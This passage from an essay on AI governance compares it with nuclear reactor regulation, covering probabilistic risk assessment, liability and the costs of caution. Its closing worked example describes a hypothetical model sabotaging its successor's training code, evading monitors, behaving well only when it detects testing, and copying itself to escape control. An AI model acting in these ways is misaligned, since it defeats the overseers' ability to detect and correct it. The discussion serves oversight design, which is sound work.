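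*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce such estimates. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they imagine the highest plausible level while the rest stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system's competence, such as skill at hacking, as well as harm from its mistakes.

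For each danger they then trace a chain of causes, forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, much as reactor analysts use event trees and fault trees. They estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Here is a chain with invented numbers:

1. The model can break into a bank's computers: 1 in 2.
2. Someone uses it to try: 1 in 10.
3. The attack causes serious financial damage: 1 in 50.

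Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000. Assessors report this as one of nine likelihood bands rather than as a precise figure. The bands run from odds of at least one in ten down to less than one in a trillion. Assessors also choose one of six levels of severity, then use a table to convert the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. At each stage they record their assumptions and evidence, and how much the answer would change if an important assumption were wrong.

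In the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors first make their estimates separately. If the estimates differ widely, the assessors compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that still seems well justified. Rasmussen's team instead averaged its two control-rod figures. Keeping the highest justified estimate prevents a very low estimate from offsetting a high one, but it also lets one pessimistic assessor determine the result.

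Their method of combining dangers may also understate the total, because the summary shows the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 100, but the highest single estimate is still 1 in 1,000. A second table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader can spot the problem.

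Unknown ways of failing are harder to handle, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list them all. They suggest three partial remedies. The first is to work through the whole list of system features, which should turn up dangers that assessors would miss if they considered only the well-known ones. The second is to repeat the assessment and add what they have learned. The third is to leave an "ample buffer" in the estimate for dangers that nobody has imagined. The first two are sensible, but assessors cannot work out from a list of features how big the buffer should be.

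In late 2001 the owner of the Davis-Besse reactor used a risk assessment to justify postponing an inspection for cracks, and the NRC accepted an added core-damage risk of about 5 in a million. When workers inspected the reactor in early 2002, they found that leaking coolant had corroded through the steel of the vessel head, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the pressure. The NRC later put the chance of core damage while the hole existed at about 6 in 1,000. The two figures cover different periods, but the second is over a thousand times higher, mainly because the first left out this corrosion.

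Omissions are more likely in risk assessments of AI. Analysts can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but they cannot divide a neural network this way. A capable model might also develop a new way to fail while pursuing its task. Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. To reduce omissions, they cover many dangers roughly instead of a few precisely. That seems reasonable, although their tool was still in early user testing in 2025. Two teams could usefully check the tool by assessing the same model separately and seeing whether they chose similar bands.

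### Where the comparison weakens

Everyone at the 1972 hearing agreed on the outline of a loss-of-coolant accident. They disagreed about quantities such as how fast water would refill the core, and researchers could build equipment to measure many of these. AI experts often disagree about even the outline of an accident. Some expect training to produce systems that seek power over people. Others doubt this, or think people would notice and stop it long before it became dangerous. A rule like the one of 1973 cannot settle this disagreement, because it starts from an accident that both sides already accept.

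AI systems also change much faster than reactors. The 1973 rule lasted fifteen years before the NRC allowed a realistic alternative. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust their models and software, and people find new uses for them. They want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. This would be a big improvement on a permit that stays valid after conditions change. But automatic expiry does not help if a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

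Outsiders also have less access to knowledge about AI than they had about reactors. Government money paid for much reactor research, so intervenors could find qualified sceptics at Oak Ridge and in Idaho. Most experts on the newest AI models work for the companies that build them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, worry that companies will use their best models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight, to develop better ones. They compare this with Japan, where researchers found that regulation before the Fukushima accident had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

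Kierans and colleagues chose to compare AI with civilian reactors instead of nuclear weapons. Critics of the weapons comparison point out that governments controlled the bomb centrally and that building it required scarce physical materials. Private companies built and ran reactors under licence, which is closer to how AI companies operate today. But the reactor comparison is also imperfect, because a thief can copy a stolen AI model, and a system that evades control might copy itself. A melted core stays where it is, and even a large release of radioactivity gets weaker as it spreads.

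They also suggest a cap on liability, modeled on the 1957 insurance law, to encourage companies to accept strict safety standards. Amodei disagrees. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that obeying AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei has the better argument. The 1957 law provided cover for about a twelfth of the AEC's own worst-case estimate, and a company that expects others to bear most of a disaster's cost has less reason to prevent it.

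*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four groups, covering the early history of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group, which is fairly new, deals mainly with the kind of regulation that reactors had. Researchers in this group are quite optimistic. They want developers to show that certain risks stay below set limits, and many want a single outside regulator and proper reporting of accidents and near misses.

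Hatz found that researchers often pointed out where the nuclear comparison fails. They noted that AI is software and therefore hard to inspect, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly, and that the world has no shared view of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz concludes that the comparison is still a useful source of concepts, warnings and bold ideas, even when nobody can copy an institution directly. This seems right, and the reactor disputes are mostly useful as warnings. But Hatz included only works that drew on the nuclear case to make recommendations for AI. People who found the comparison useless had little reason to write such a work, so the review probably somewhat overstates its usefulness. Nuclear history also happened only once, so nobody can check whether different procedures would have worked better.

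### What excessive caution costs

Some people draw the opposite lesson from reactors, which is that regulators imposed huge costs for small gains in safety. David Okrent of the ACRS, who had spent years asking for more safety research, said, "If you're not [pursuing safety] cost-effectively, you're killing people." If a cautious rule leads a utility to burn coal instead of building a reactor, people breathe dirtier air.

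Good evidence supports this view. The AEC and NRC often ordered design changes while plants were under construction, usually without comparing costs and benefits. One reactor had received 64 such orders by 1976. In a Department of Energy survey, utility executives named regulation as a contributing factor in 38 of 100 decisions to cancel a reactor. No company began building a new American plant between 1978 and 2013. Some of the caution was also unnecessary. Most plants later got permission to raise their power, some by as much as 20%, with better calculations and sometimes small changes to the equipment.

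The large pipe break that dominated the hearing has never happened. By the early 2000s American plants had run for about 2,500 reactor-years, and the few losses of coolant had come from stuck valves and leaking pump seals. By the 3/*n* rule, that record only rules out large breaks more frequent than about one in 830 reactor-years. The fracture tests at Oak Ridge, though done on vessels rather than pipes, give some further reason to think that thick steel rarely fails without warning.

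The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because executives had an incentive to blame regulators, and even by their account, most of the 100 decisions did not involve regulation. Electricity demand was no longer growing as fast as expected, interest rates were very high, and some utilities managed construction badly. Companies had to make many of the expensive late changes because they had started building before anyone had answered the safety questions, so earlier research might have saved money.

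Safety rules sometimes paid for themselves too. Utilities were furious about a 1990 rule that made them measure how well their maintenance worked, but it reduced breakdowns and saved them money. Plants' output rose from about 55% of capacity in the early 1980s to nearly 90% later, while emergency shutdowns fell by about three-quarters. The Three Mile Island accident did little damage to public health but destroyed a reactor worth about a billion dollars. Some requirements seem to have been well worth their cost and others not, and for years the regulator made little effort to find out which.

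Delay could be expensive in AI as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people will die because of each month's delay. A rough calculation shows what a delay would have to achieve. Suppose that waiting two months postpones all the benefits of AI by two months, and that a catastrophe would forfeit fifty years of them:

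2 months ÷ 600 months = about 0.33%

The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than a third of a percentage point. This threshold is lower if we also count the people a catastrophe would kill, and higher if a careless rival uses the two months to catch up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics put the total risk by 2100 at 0.12%, so on this arithmetic they should oppose the delay. The worried group put the risk at 20%, so they should support the delay if they think it would reduce that risk by more than the threshold. A panel that publishes only the risks of going ahead leaves out the downsides of delay, which are also needed for this comparison.

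### A worked example: may a model help build its successor?

Suppose a company wants to use its newest model, before releasing it to the public, to write code for training the next one. OpenAI calls this stage internal deployment. Some experts fear the model would quietly sabotage its successor or pass on its own faults. Others think the company's monitoring would catch any problem. An independent panel of seven, including known critics and defenders of the company, has to decide whether to allow this. All the figures below are invented.

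The panel first asks for two measurements. Testers hide 600 harmful changes in ordinary training code, and the company's monitors miss six of them. Their true miss rate is therefore at most about 2%, with 95% confidence. Reviewers also check 30,000 code changes from the model's earlier work and find no attempt at sabotage. The 3/*n* rule puts the model's rate at no more than one attempt per 10,000 changes, also with 95% confidence.

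The panel then needs a cautious assumption, because a model may hide sabotage better than human testers do. It agrees to treat the monitors as five times worse than measured, so that they miss 10% of attempts. It also sets a limit, which is that the expected number of harmful changes that get through must not exceed 0.01. The number of changes the model may make is therefore:

0.01 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.10) = 1,000

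The members would not all have chosen a factor of five, and the table shows how much this matters.

| Assumption about the monitors | Share of attempts missed | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| They do as well against the model as against testers | 2% | 5,000 |
| They do five times worse | 10% | 1,000 |
| They catch nothing | 100% | 100 |

The panel allows 1,000 changes over 60 days. The model may not alter the monitoring software or use the internet, and the company must stop if its research speeds up so much that reviewers fall behind. Meanwhile, researchers must run a harder experiment, in which they train a copy of the model to sabotage its successor and see whether monitors who do not know about the training catch it. Wisakanto and colleagues list deliberately flawed models of this kind among their tools for studying new dangers. The permission lapses if the experiment is not finished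 in 60 days, or if the company retrains the model, changes the monitors or finds a real attempt at sabotage.

The panel publishes its decision with the measurements, the factor of five, the expected cost of the delay and the five-to-two vote. It withholds the details of the six changes that got through, but states whether seeing them would be likely to change a reader's conclusion. The two dissenters explain that both measurements depend on the model behaving the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is checking. If it doesn't, it may be much more willing to attempt sabotage than the record suggests, and much better at hiding it. Both safety margins would then fail for the same reason, as spare pumps do when they share a faulty valve.

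The harder experiment could change some votes, though a copy trained to commit sabotage may not act like a model that developed the aim on its own. The experiment would do little to settle how long people need to learn to control systems far more capable than this one. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) answers that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, probably under an agreement with China, and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Several uneventful 60-day trials would probably encourage Amodei, but Lifland could reply that the models tested were too weak to pose the real danger.
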